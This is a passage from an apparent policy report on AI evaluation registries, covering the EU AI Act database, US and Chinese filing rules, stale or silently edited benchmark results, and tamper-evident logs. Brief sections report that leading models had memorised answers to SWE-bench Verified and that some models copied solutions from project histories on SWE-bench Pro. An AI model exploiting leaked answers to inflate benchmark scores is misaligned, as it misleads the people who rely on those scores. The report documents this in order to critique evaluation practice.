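The European Commission has to build and run the database, and its *Article 71* requires most of the database to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Other indexes could then copy the entries without extracting them from PDFs. The main exception covers police, migration and border-control systems, whose entries go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. When a company tests a system on real users before launch, the public sees the test's entry only if the company agrees.

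The hospital buyer from earlier would normally find no entry for a tool that reads X-rays, because medical devices count as high-risk under a separate part of the act and Article 49 covers only Annex III. ChatGPT for Healthcare would need an entry only if OpenAI intended it for a listed use such as emergency triage. A product's intended use depends largely on the provider's own instructions and sales material, so a sentence in the terms of use could keep a product out of the database.

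### What an entry contains

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the fields. There are three sets of them, depending on who is registering.

| Field | High-risk system | System its provider considers exempt | Public body using a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trade name and other identifier | Yes | Yes | Link to the provider's entry |
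| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data used and operating logic | Short description | No | No |
| Legal ground for the exemption | No | Yes | No |
| On the market, withdrawn or recalled | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU countries where it is available | Yes | No | No |
| Outside assessor's certificate | If there is one | No | No |
| Declaration of conformity | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No | No |
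| Summaries of impact assessments | No | No | Yes |

None of the fields is for test results. The declaration of conformity is the provider's signed statement that the system meets the act's requirements, and it gives a buyer no scores. The instructions for use are more helpful because Article 13 of the act requires them to state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. Some results will therefore reach the database inside a document, and an index would have to extract them with the same methods as any other crawler and would be prone to the same errors.

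The fields also leave out the model a product is built on. A search for GPT-6.2 Astra would find products built on it only if their providers happened to mention the name. The last field for high-risk systems, an optional web address for further information, could partly make up for this if providers used it to link to a system card or to records in Every Eval Ever.

### Systems that providers exempt themselves

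Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk rules if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts job applications into folders by date might qualify, but software that ranks the applicants would not. The provider doesn't need anyone's approval, but it must document its assessment and register the system.

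In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop this second registration duty, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *A view from Brussels*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators saw a loophole in it. Companies with harmless products had a fair complaint about paperwork, but the critics had the better argument, because an authority can ask for a provider's written assessment only if it knows the system exists. Without an entry, a provider that wrongly exempted itself would look the same as one with no relevant product.

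The European Parliament and the EU's member states rejected the proposal. When negotiators reached a provisional deal in May 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported that providers would again have to register systems they consider exempt. The preamble to the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says such registration "remains crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability.

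The Commission did get a shorter form. The law deleted two fields, one for a brief summary of why the provider considers the system exempt and one for the countries where it is available. Readers will see which legal condition the provider relies on, but not its reasons. The change saves companies very little work, since they still have to write the full assessment. Readers can still compare the system's stated purpose with the legal condition. If an entry lists the purpose as "ranking job applicants" and the legal ground as "narrow procedural task", the regulator should question it.

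### A duty without a database

The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The technical standards that companies need in order to show compliance were late, so the EU amended the act in July. The amendment, usually known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the start to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys.

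However, this delay applies only to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the act's third chapter, and the duty to register is in Section 5. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that whatever the amendment did not delay applies from August 2, 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital laws, records in *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* that the duty "formally remains applicable" from that date. Read literally, the act has therefore required companies to register since August, but the Commission will not open the database until the second half of 2027, according to Henning's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (2026), published by the news site Euractiv.

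The duty to register probably has no practical effect until December 2027, though the amendment does not settle the matter. Article 49 applies to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the delayed Section 1. A regulator who wanted to punish a missing entry today would therefore have to rely on a definition that does not yet apply. The usual fine for a provider that fails to register also depends on Article 16, which is in the delayed Section 3. Neither A&O Shearman nor Cooley lists registration among the things companies had to do by August.

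The delay also affects how many systems the database will contain when it opens. Under the amended act, systems already on the market before the new start date are subject to the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original act, as saying that a hiring tool launched before December 2, 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless someone substantially alters it.

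Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the timetable is an incentive to launch risky systems early. That is plausible, although nobody has yet measured such a rush. Systems may also lose the exemption sooner than its critics expect, because AI products change often. A hiring tool could well count as significantly changed if its maker replaces the underlying model. But the maker will usually be the first to judge this, and it has no duty to tell anyone if it decides the change isn't significant. For the first few years, a missing entry in the database could mean that the system is old, that the law doesn't list its use, or that someone broke the law, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which.

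### Fines in the EU

Once the delayed sections apply, a provider that breaks its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this concession to somewhat larger companies known as small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would risk a fine of at most €3 million.

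National authorities will supervise most providers. The Commission's AI Office supervises companies that build a system on their own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT for Healthcare, with exceptions in areas such as policing and banking. If the office finds that such a company has broken the act, it first sends the company its preliminary findings. It can then order the company to comply, with or without a fine. If the company ignores the order, the office can add a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each further day. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, that would be up to €500,000 a day.

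The office must publish these decisions and name the company. The public would learn about an unregistered system from such a decision even before the provider filed an entry. But the national authorities will probably matter more for the database, because many hiring, education and credit tools come from smaller firms that build on someone else's model.

### General-purpose models and their confidential files

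The database covers systems, so a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra has no entry of its own. The act has separate rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. A general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to pose *systemic risk*, meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or after it becomes clear that it will. The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date.

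A buyer can learn from the EU's list of systemic-risk models that a model is large and that its provider has extra duties, but not how the model performed in evaluations. Providers must evaluate these models, test them adversarially, and record their evaluation strategies and results in a technical file. They give the file to the AI Office on request, and EU officials must keep any trade secrets in it confidential. Companies that signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for these models also send the office a safety report on each one. They have agreed to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

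Providers of high-risk systems also keep technical files for regulators, including test reports and the metrics behind them. Buyers will therefore be unable to see Europe's best evaluation evidence. Some of this secrecy is justified, because details of the tests could enable misuse, but the existence of a file rarely needs to be secret. If the Commission added to its public list the date it last received a safety report for each model, readers could see which models had an old report and which had none.

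The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

### Publication and filing in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. When a developer releases a new model or substantially changes an old one, it must publish a transparency report on its website with the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face stricter rules, including a requirement to add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

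Unlike Annex VIII, SB 53 requires a public account of test results, but it doesn't create a directory. Developers post the reports on their own sites, much as employers post their own audit summaries under New York City's law on hiring software. A reader who doesn't know which companies SB 53 covers cannot tell whether a report is missing. SB 53 also doesn't set a file format or a fixed address like that of security.txt, so a crawler has to search each site for the reports.

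Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The public cannot use the state's public-records law to obtain these filings. Developers may redact published reports to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

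The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company subject to the stricter rules, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest it is negligible. The risk of an embarrassing lawsuit by the state's attorney general probably deters companies more.

New York's legislature rewrote the state's RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's SB 53 closely. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has filed under it yet. Unlike SB 53, it has a dedicated regulator, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with this office by filing a statement that identifies the company and its owners, but their evaluations stay on their own websites. They must also report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

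At the federal level, testing of frontier models is voluntary. The government withheld its testing framework in August 2026 and released part of it in September. Because the framework is voluntary, outsiders have no list of models that should have been tested and cannot use the framework to identify those that were missed.

### China's filing lists

Since August 2023, China has required companies to file generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rule applies to services that the public can use and that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. Before launch, the provider carries out a security assessment and submits it to the regulator, which publishes a list of the services it has accepted. The list had 302 services at the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. Companies that build an app on a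 listed model go through a lighter registration with the regulator's local office.

A list entry has only a few fields, including the name of the service, the company, the province and the date. For the tests behind it, a 2024 technical standard called for providers to write at least 2,000 questions on 31 kinds of risk, check at least 1,000 of the model's answers, and make sure at least 90% were acceptable. The public list shows none of the results, so a service that scored 90% looks the same as one that scored 99%. One of the largest groups of questions covers political content, and those results would be of little use to a hospital.

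In China, apps have to display the name and filing number of the model they use, so a user can go from a product to the entry for its model. Annex VIII has no such link, and adding one would improve the EU's system.

The penalty is also simpler. A service cannot legally launch without filing, and the regulator can shut down one that does, so the list is probably fairly complete for well-known public chatbots. It doesn't cover tools that a company uses only internally.

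### Registers of government algorithms

Some governments also register the algorithms they use. The United Kingdom published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing such tools, in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. A record explains what the tool does, who is responsible for it and how it affects decisions, and the template includes a field for the model's performance. The requirement is government policy and carries no statutory penalty. By January 2025 the public collection had 33 records, which a parliamentary committee criticised as far too few for a government promoting AI across its services.

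The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority's risk-scoring had helped to wrongly label thousands of parents as benefit fraudsters. Public bodies fill it in voluntarily. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations it had surveyed were using or trying out 433 AI systems. Only about 5% of these were in the register. Some of the others were experiments that might never have needed an entry, so the figure overstates the failure. The audit is still a good model for checking any registry, because the auditors asked organisations directly about their systems instead of starting from the entries.

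Both governments asked their own staff for entries and received few, even though staff have no trade secrets or competitors to worry about. This suggests that inertia explains much of what is missing from registries generally.

### A proposal for national registries of frontier models

None of these laws creates a public directory of frontier models with their test results. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments build something close to one. Developers would register each qualifying model before deployment and confirm or update its entry twice a year. The entry would include the model's parameter count, the computing power and data used to train it, the security measures around it, and the methods and results of any evaluations the developer ran.

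Registration would mostly require developers to report facts they already have, and the government would not decide whether a model could go on sale. McKernon and colleagues argue that this is ordinary practice elsewhere. For example, EU chemicals law makes companies register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, with data on its safety. American rules on dangerous pathogens also require inspections and background checks. The comparison is persuasive on why a government needs to know what exists, but weaker on how registration would work, because a chemical stays the same after registration, while a developer can alter a model overnight.

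The most original part of the proposal is its enforcement, which relies mainly on a rule that third parties may use only registered models and must check that a model is registered. Fines, set as a percentage of the developer's annual turnover, are secondary. If a developer skipped registration, a hospital's lawyers would find no entry for the model and the hospital could not sign the contract. The developer would lose the sale without a regulator having to discover the omission and go to court. The rule would probably work well for large customers, whose lawyers already check such things, but it would do little about individuals who download a model and run it on their own computers.

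The rule also conflicts somewhat with another recommendation, that the registry should be "pragmatically confidential and secure". Customers can check registration only if at least the names and versions of registered models are public. Governments would get the evaluation results, while buyers might learn only whether a model is registered. That would serve the proposal's main purpose of giving governments the insight into AI that they have into other industries. The hospital, however, would still have to look for the results elsewhere.

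To limit paperwork, the proposal groups models into families and lets developers keep information current only for the most capable model on each measure. Entries for the smaller, cheaper models that many buyers choose could therefore be out of date or thin. Entries also include only evaluations that the developer conducted, so the registry could omit a critical study by AISI or a university. A field for third-party results would be easy to add, and it would create no work for developers if evaluators could fill it in themselves.

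The proposal sets the registration threshold just above the models available in September 2024, which would have kept the first list short. The same threshold would now cover many models, some of them cheap and widely copied, so a government would have to keep raising it or accept a much larger registry than it planned.

### Overdue results and unused fines

American drug law includes a duty to report that the government does not enforce. Sponsors of many clinical trials must submit their results to ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing the main measurements, and the law allows fines of more than $10,000 for each day of delay. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre of the University of Oxford published a study in *The Lancet* of every trial whose results were due under the rules, using registry data they downloaded every month from March 2018 to September 2019.

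| What the sponsor did | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted results on time | 1,722 | 41% |
| Submitted results late | 964 | 23% |
| Submitted no results | 1,523 | 36% |
| All trials due | 4,209 | 100% |

The FDA had not fined anyone, although a sponsor one year late could in theory have owed over $3.6 million. Early difficulties with the law are unlikely to explain the poor compliance, because it had not improved since July 2018.

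The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many sponsors would have reported without the law, but it does show large differences between sponsors. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors, and about twelve times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. Large organisations have staff to meet such deadlines, and they have more to lose from a bad relationship with the regulator. If the EU's fines also go unused, OpenAI and Google will probably still file their entries. The gaps will be among small vendors with a single hiring or credit-scoring tool, the companies buyers can learn least about from other sources.

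DeVito and colleagues could count the late trials because the registry records when each trial finished, so anyone can compare that date with the date of the results. Annex VIII has no field for the date a system went on the market, so readers won't be able to tell from an entry whether the provider registered before the launch, as the law requires. The Commission has until the second half of 2027 to design the form, and it could at least offer the date as an optional field.

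## Entries that go out of date

Even an entry that a provider files on time describes the product only as it was that day. A *stale entry* no longer matches the model, document or test it describes. An entry can go stale because the developer changed the model, somebody edited or moved the document, the test stopped measuring what readers think it measures, or nobody maintains the entry any more. A check for one of these problems usually misses the others. For example, a crawler that re-reads a system card every day will not detect a new model if the developer doesn't update the card.

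### Changes to the model

On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. Google later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which Gallagher takes as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model. If so, anyone who looked up Deep Think in a registry that week would have found evaluations of the previous model.

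Outsiders can detect some changes of this kind by asking a model the same questions repeatedly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that does this to track which of more than 400 social issues a model refuses to write about. The researchers ran it on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, OpenAI's moderation filter and the Chinese model DeepSeek, and found that it could detect policy changes the companies had not announced.

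A registry could run a small set of questions against each listed service every week and flag the entry when the answers change. It would need to ignore small changes, because models often answer the same question differently. With 400 questions and a refusal rate near 10%, the measured rate could differ by as much as four percentage points between two runs by chance. The method can't show whether the developer replaced the weights or only adjusted a filter, but either change casts doubt on the older results.

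### Changes to the document

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared copies of the post saved by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages. Several scores had changed, and some changed again by the next evening.

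| Score in the post | 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | Next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (hacking) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate of each model's performance. Not every change helped OpenAI, since two of Anthropic's models gained one to two points on HealthBench Professional. An engineer who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI said he wasn't surprised by late changes, because test settings often shift in the last days before a launch, but he wanted companies to report what they had changed. An index that collected the post at 5:20 p.m. would have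 recorded half the hallucination rate that OpenAI was reporting a day later, and its link would still have worked but led to a page with the new figure.

Companies also replace documents openly. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a new version of its safety policy that dropped a promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outstripped the company's ability to control them (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, CNN). Any entry that credited Anthropic with that promise became wrong the same day, but the announcement gave registry operators a reason to check.

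A document that disappears causes less confusion, because the broken link is easy to spot. Web pages disappear often. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer available.

### When a test loses its meaning

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports. The model gets the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after software engineers filtered out faulty problems from a larger set, and developers soon quoted scores on it at nearly every major model launch.

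In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. It had examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a model that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails.

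About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16%, are flawed. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. A score above 84% could easily mean that the model had seen the answers. OpenAI found evidence that every leading model it tested had seen some of them. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one of the original fixes word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another fix when given little more than the problem's reference number.

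OpenAI competes on these scores, so it is not a neutral judge of them, but it published examples that anyone can check. The old scores, such as the 74.9% one model got in 2025, are still accurate, but they no longer support the conclusions people drew from them. A registry therefore needs to attach the warning to the benchmark, so that it applies to every score, including any that people submit later.

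Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, still lists the benchmark and its scores on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, under the label "Flawed". Further down, the page repeats an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems are faulty, well below the 16% that OpenAI's audit implies, so the label is more current than the estimate.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, less than five months after making it. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On July 8, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. The estimate is based on two counts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 flawed tasks out of 731, and five human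 developers found 249. OpenAI did not name a successor.

In June, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its combined coding index after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Replacing it with a different test raised the score of OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, though the agent hadn't changed. A registry that had copied the old score would now show a score 11 points too low on the same index.

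Benchmarks are rarely formally retired. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) attributes this to inertia, since no regulator requires anyone to check whether an old benchmark still works. It proposes criteria for retiring a benchmark fully or in part, ideally with both its creators and public bodies involved. A registry could at least record who retired a benchmark, when and why.

### Entries that nobody maintains

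Developers merge, run out of money or lose interest in old products, and their entries stay up. Evaluation Cards has a "lifecycle_status" field, which shows whether a model or benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded. Reuel and colleagues explain that the software does not fill in this field. It appears on the site only if a developer supplies it, so a well-kept entry and an abandoned one can look the same. This is a weak way to identify outdated entries, because a developer that has abandoned an entry is unlikely to come back and update it.

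ClinicalTrials.gov handles outdated entries better. Sponsors have to review their entries at least once a year. If a trial has passed its planned completion date and nobody has confirmed its status for two years, the site changes the status to "Unknown". This takes no effort from the sponsor, and readers learn that they should not rely on the entry. An AI registry could do the same after a much shorter time.

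### How often to check

Junghoo Cho and Hector Garcia-Molina, computer scientists then at Stanford, worked out in 2000 how current a copy of a web page is likely to be. Suppose a page changes at random moments, λ times a day on average, and an index re-reads it every I days. The chance that the page is still unchanged t days after a visit is e^(−λt). The average of this over the whole interval is the share of time that the copy is current:

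(1/I) ∫₀ᴵ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

For a page that changes every 60 days on average, λ is 1/60, and weekly checks make λI equal to 7/60.

| Time between checks | λI | Share of time the copy is current |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 7 days | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| 30 days | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 91 days | 1.52 | 0.51 |
| 182 days | 3.03 | 0.31 |

A crawler can easily check entries every day, so the lower rows matter mainly for registries that rely on people. With the twice-yearly confirmations that McKernon and colleagues propose for national registries, information that changes every 60 days would be current less than a third of the time. Information that changes every two years would be current 89% of the time, and the number of parameters in a finished model doesn't change at all. Evaluation results and safety measures change more often, and they are what a buyer most needs to know.

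Developers could instead report each change within two weeks. An entry would then be out of date only if a change had happened in the last 14 days, so it would be current e^(−14/60), or 79%, of the time. Monthly checks would achieve the same rate but need about twice as many filings. The twice-yearly confirmation would still help catch changes that a developer forgot to report.

A reader who knows when somebody last checked an entry can estimate the chance that it is still current. If the page changes at random times, once every 60 days on average, the chance that it is still the same 90 days after the check is e^(−90/60), or 22%.

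The formula treats every edit alike, even a corrected comma, and assumes that edits come at a steady rate. But edits to launch documents tend to cluster in the first few days, as OpenAI's did, so a crawler should visit a new system card several times a day at first and then less often.

Cho and Garcia-Molina showed that when an operator can make only a limited number of visits, visiting all pages equally often keeps copies more current than making most of the visits to the pages that change most. Suppose one page changes every two days, another changes every 60 days, and the operator can make 31 visits in 60 days. If the first page gets 30 visits and the second gets one, each copy is current 63% of the time. With equal visits, the first copy is current 44% of the time and the second 97%, an average of 71%. The first page goes out of date so quickly that extra visits to it help very little.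 An operator may still decide that one page matters more than another.

### Dates, labels and old copies

Version numbers help readers tell which scores they can compare. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the tools and token limits it gives models on SWE-bench Verified, and scores improved significantly. It raised its version number to 2.0.0, retested key models, and set its main graph to show only results from that version onwards. Its log also lists three smaller updates that it did not expect to affect scores. Recording a new version number takes an evaluator a few minutes per update. But if somebody copies a score without its version number, which is easy to do when a registry has no field for it, readers can't tell which other scores it is comparable to.

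An expiry date works even if nobody notices a change. A security.txt file must have one, as described earlier. But any fixed period is arbitrary, since some of OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra lasted only hours while other facts about a model stay true for years. Staufer and colleagues suggest that auditors state what would make their findings obsolete, which suits AI better. An audit entry could expire after a year or when the developer releases a new version, whichever comes first. It should then stay in the registry, marked as unconfirmed, because an old audit is more useful than none.

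A status label such as "Flawed" is easy to understand but gives no detail. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should also publish audit results, the hidden requirements its tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of problems. Anyone could calculate this second score for many old results by leaving out the faulty questions, without running the model again. This only works if the tester kept the model's mark on every question, as Every Eval Ever's companion files allow, and not just the total.

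Registries should also keep entries for models that developers have withdrawn. A hospital may have made a purchase based on such an entry, and a regulator investigating an accident needs to know what the registry showed at the time. Google's Android Bench, which scores models on Android programming, moved six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT OSS 120B, to its archive on July 8, 2026. Android Developers' *Changelog* names each one and gives the date, so a reader who can't find one of them on the leaderboard can learn why.

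An archived copy preserves what the submitter relied on even if the source document later changes, which version numbers and labels cannot do. Anyone can ask the Internet Archive to save a page, and a registry could do this automatically for every new entry.

### Catching silent edits

A program can compare each new copy of a document with the last one and report the differences. Open Terms Archive, a public project, has tracked 56 policy documents from 12 generative AI services this way since November 11, 2025. It checks them twice a day. For a page that changes about every 60 days, that keeps the archive's copy current more than 99% of the time. Most of the documents are terms and policies, but the same method would work for system cards. Most edits are trivial, so somebody still has to read the differences to find the ones that matter.

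The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, runs a monitor called Watchtower that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that Watchtower had detected the removal of several voluntary safety commitments from Anthropic's transparency pages around the end of February, apparently without notice. Anthropic had made the commitments with the Biden administration in 2023, and it then said that it still stood by them. The monitor detected a change in what the company displayed, which is weaker evidence of a change in what it did. But without the monitor, Anthropic might never have had to state its position on the commitments. Many of Watchtower's more recent cases, such as Google's Deep Think update, concern alleged breaches or changes that companies announced themselves.

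The changes to OpenAI's launch post were discovered less systematically, after a reporter had trouble opening the link. The Internet Archive happened to have saved the page several times, but it saved nothing between 3:11 p.m. and about 5:20 p.m., so any edit that OpenAI made and reversed in that time would have left no trace.

Monitoring projects can also lapse. A larger collection, Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, with 141 documents from 48 services, began in 2023 as a law school project at Sciences Po in Paris. Volunteers took it over when the research ended, and tracking stopped on December 1, 2025. A registry operator would be a more durable host because it has to revisit the same documents anyway.

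### Tamper-evident logs

When a monitor and a company disagree about what a page used to contain, a *tamper-evident log* can settle the dispute. It is a list that anyone can add to under the operator's rules, and in which any later alteration is detectable.

The simplest design is a chain of hashes, in which each record includes the hash of the record before it. If somebody alters record 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in record 501. To hide the alteration, the operator would have to rewrite every later record, and anyone who had saved the newest hash would see that it had changed. Code repositories on GitHub and Hugging Face already link their versions in much the same way. However, a long chain is slow to check, because a reader might have to work through nearly all of a million records to confirm that one old record belongs to the chain.

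A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, and so on until only one hash, the root, is left. Suppose the log holds eight records, A to H, and a reader wants to confirm that C is among them. The operator supplies three hashes, and the reader takes these steps:

1. Compute the hash of C.
2. Combine it with the hash of D to get the hash for C and D.
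3. Combine that with the hash for A and B to get the hash for A to D.
4. Combine that with the hash for E to H, and compare the result with the published root.

If the two match, C is in the log exactly as the reader has it, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different record produce the same root. The proof needs one more hash each time the log doubles in size, so a proof for one entry in a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

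The web has used such logs for more than a decade. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website belongs to its claimed owner, and in 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, issued false ones for Google and other sites. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates. In 2015 Google was reading the logs and found that a company owned by Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission.

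An AI registry could log the hash of every system card, launch post and audit report, with a new record for each new version. If OpenAI had logged each version of its launch post, anyone with a saved copy could have proved it was genuine. Since the log needs only the hash, an auditor could also log a confidential report without revealing its contents, and later prove that nobody had altered it.

A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so independent organisations need to collect and compare the roots. Getting developers to log their system cards is a bigger problem. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new public certificates that lack proof of logging, which leaves website owners little choice, but nobody rejects a system card for lacking that proof. Buyers could apply some of that pressure by making logging a condition of purchase.

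A log also cannot show that an entry is true. Its proof establishes only that the entry existed by a certain time and that nobody has changed it since. An invented score would get the same 20-hash proof as a real one. The log would hold both the 4.2% and the 2% hallucination rates, in the right order, but readers would still not know which was correct.

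## Missing entries and how to estimate them

A tamper-evident log also contains nothing about results that nobody entered. If the hospital buyer searches an index for GPT-6.2 Astra and finds nothing under medical safety, the blank could mean that nobody ran a test, that the results are private, or that the index missed a published study. The buyer should commission a test in the first case, ask OpenAI for the results in the second, and search further in the third.

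The operator of the index has a related difficulty, often called the denominator problem. Coverage is the share of existing evaluations that an index contains, and the operator can count the entries but not all the evaluations that exist. Counting possible tests instead doesn't help, because most of them aren't needed. In June 2026 the Evaluation Cards site had scores for 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, according to Reuel and colleagues. That was only 1.4% of the 3.7 million or so combinations possible with 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, but most of the missing scores would be of no use, such as a chatbot from 2023 on a new test for agents.

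The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* explains that a blank on the site means "not reported". It advises that an official may write that the collection has no safety evaluations for a model, but shouldn't treat the blank as a low score or a sign of safety. The advice is sound, but the official still doesn't know whether the tests exist.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel and colleagues also measured how much was missing from the site's existing entries. To decide what an entry should contain, they reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people, including engineers, testers and policy staff. Their software read 101,955 results from 30 organisations and computed four *signals*.

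| Signal | Question | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could somebody else repeat the test? | Whether the entry gives the temperature and the maximum answer length, and for agents also the harness, the plan of the run and its limits |
| Completeness | Does the documentation explain the benchmark? | How many of 28 fields have an entry |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | The tester's relationship to the developer, plus labels for the risks that the benchmark concerns |
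| Comparability | Can readers compare the scores? | Whether scores for the same measure differ by more than 5% |

To assess reproducibility, the software checked 50,461 groups of results, each covering one model, one benchmark and one scoring rule. At least one of the basic details was missing from 96.5% of the groups. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the groups for agents included the plan or the limits of the run. The check is lenient, since it ignores the random seed and the hardware.

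The site had scores from both the developer and somebody else for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic details, while the other entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers report their own tests less fully. That may be true, but many of these scores are copies, and the developers may have published the settings elsewhere.

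The figures for benchmarks have the same weakness. The median benchmark was 10.7% complete, or three fields out of 28. Many of the fields come from the cards that Auto-BenchmarkCard writes, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. The median benchmark almost certainly had none, even if its own paper explains its purpose and limits well. The 10.7% therefore measures how much documentation had reached the site, and probably much more exists.

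For 98.2% of the combinations, only one party had reported a score, so readers can rarely check one tester against another. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these gaps are chance, because the 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark, and on a test with 100 questions five points is only five answers. Still, the results suggest that many single-source scores would change if somebody else ran the test.

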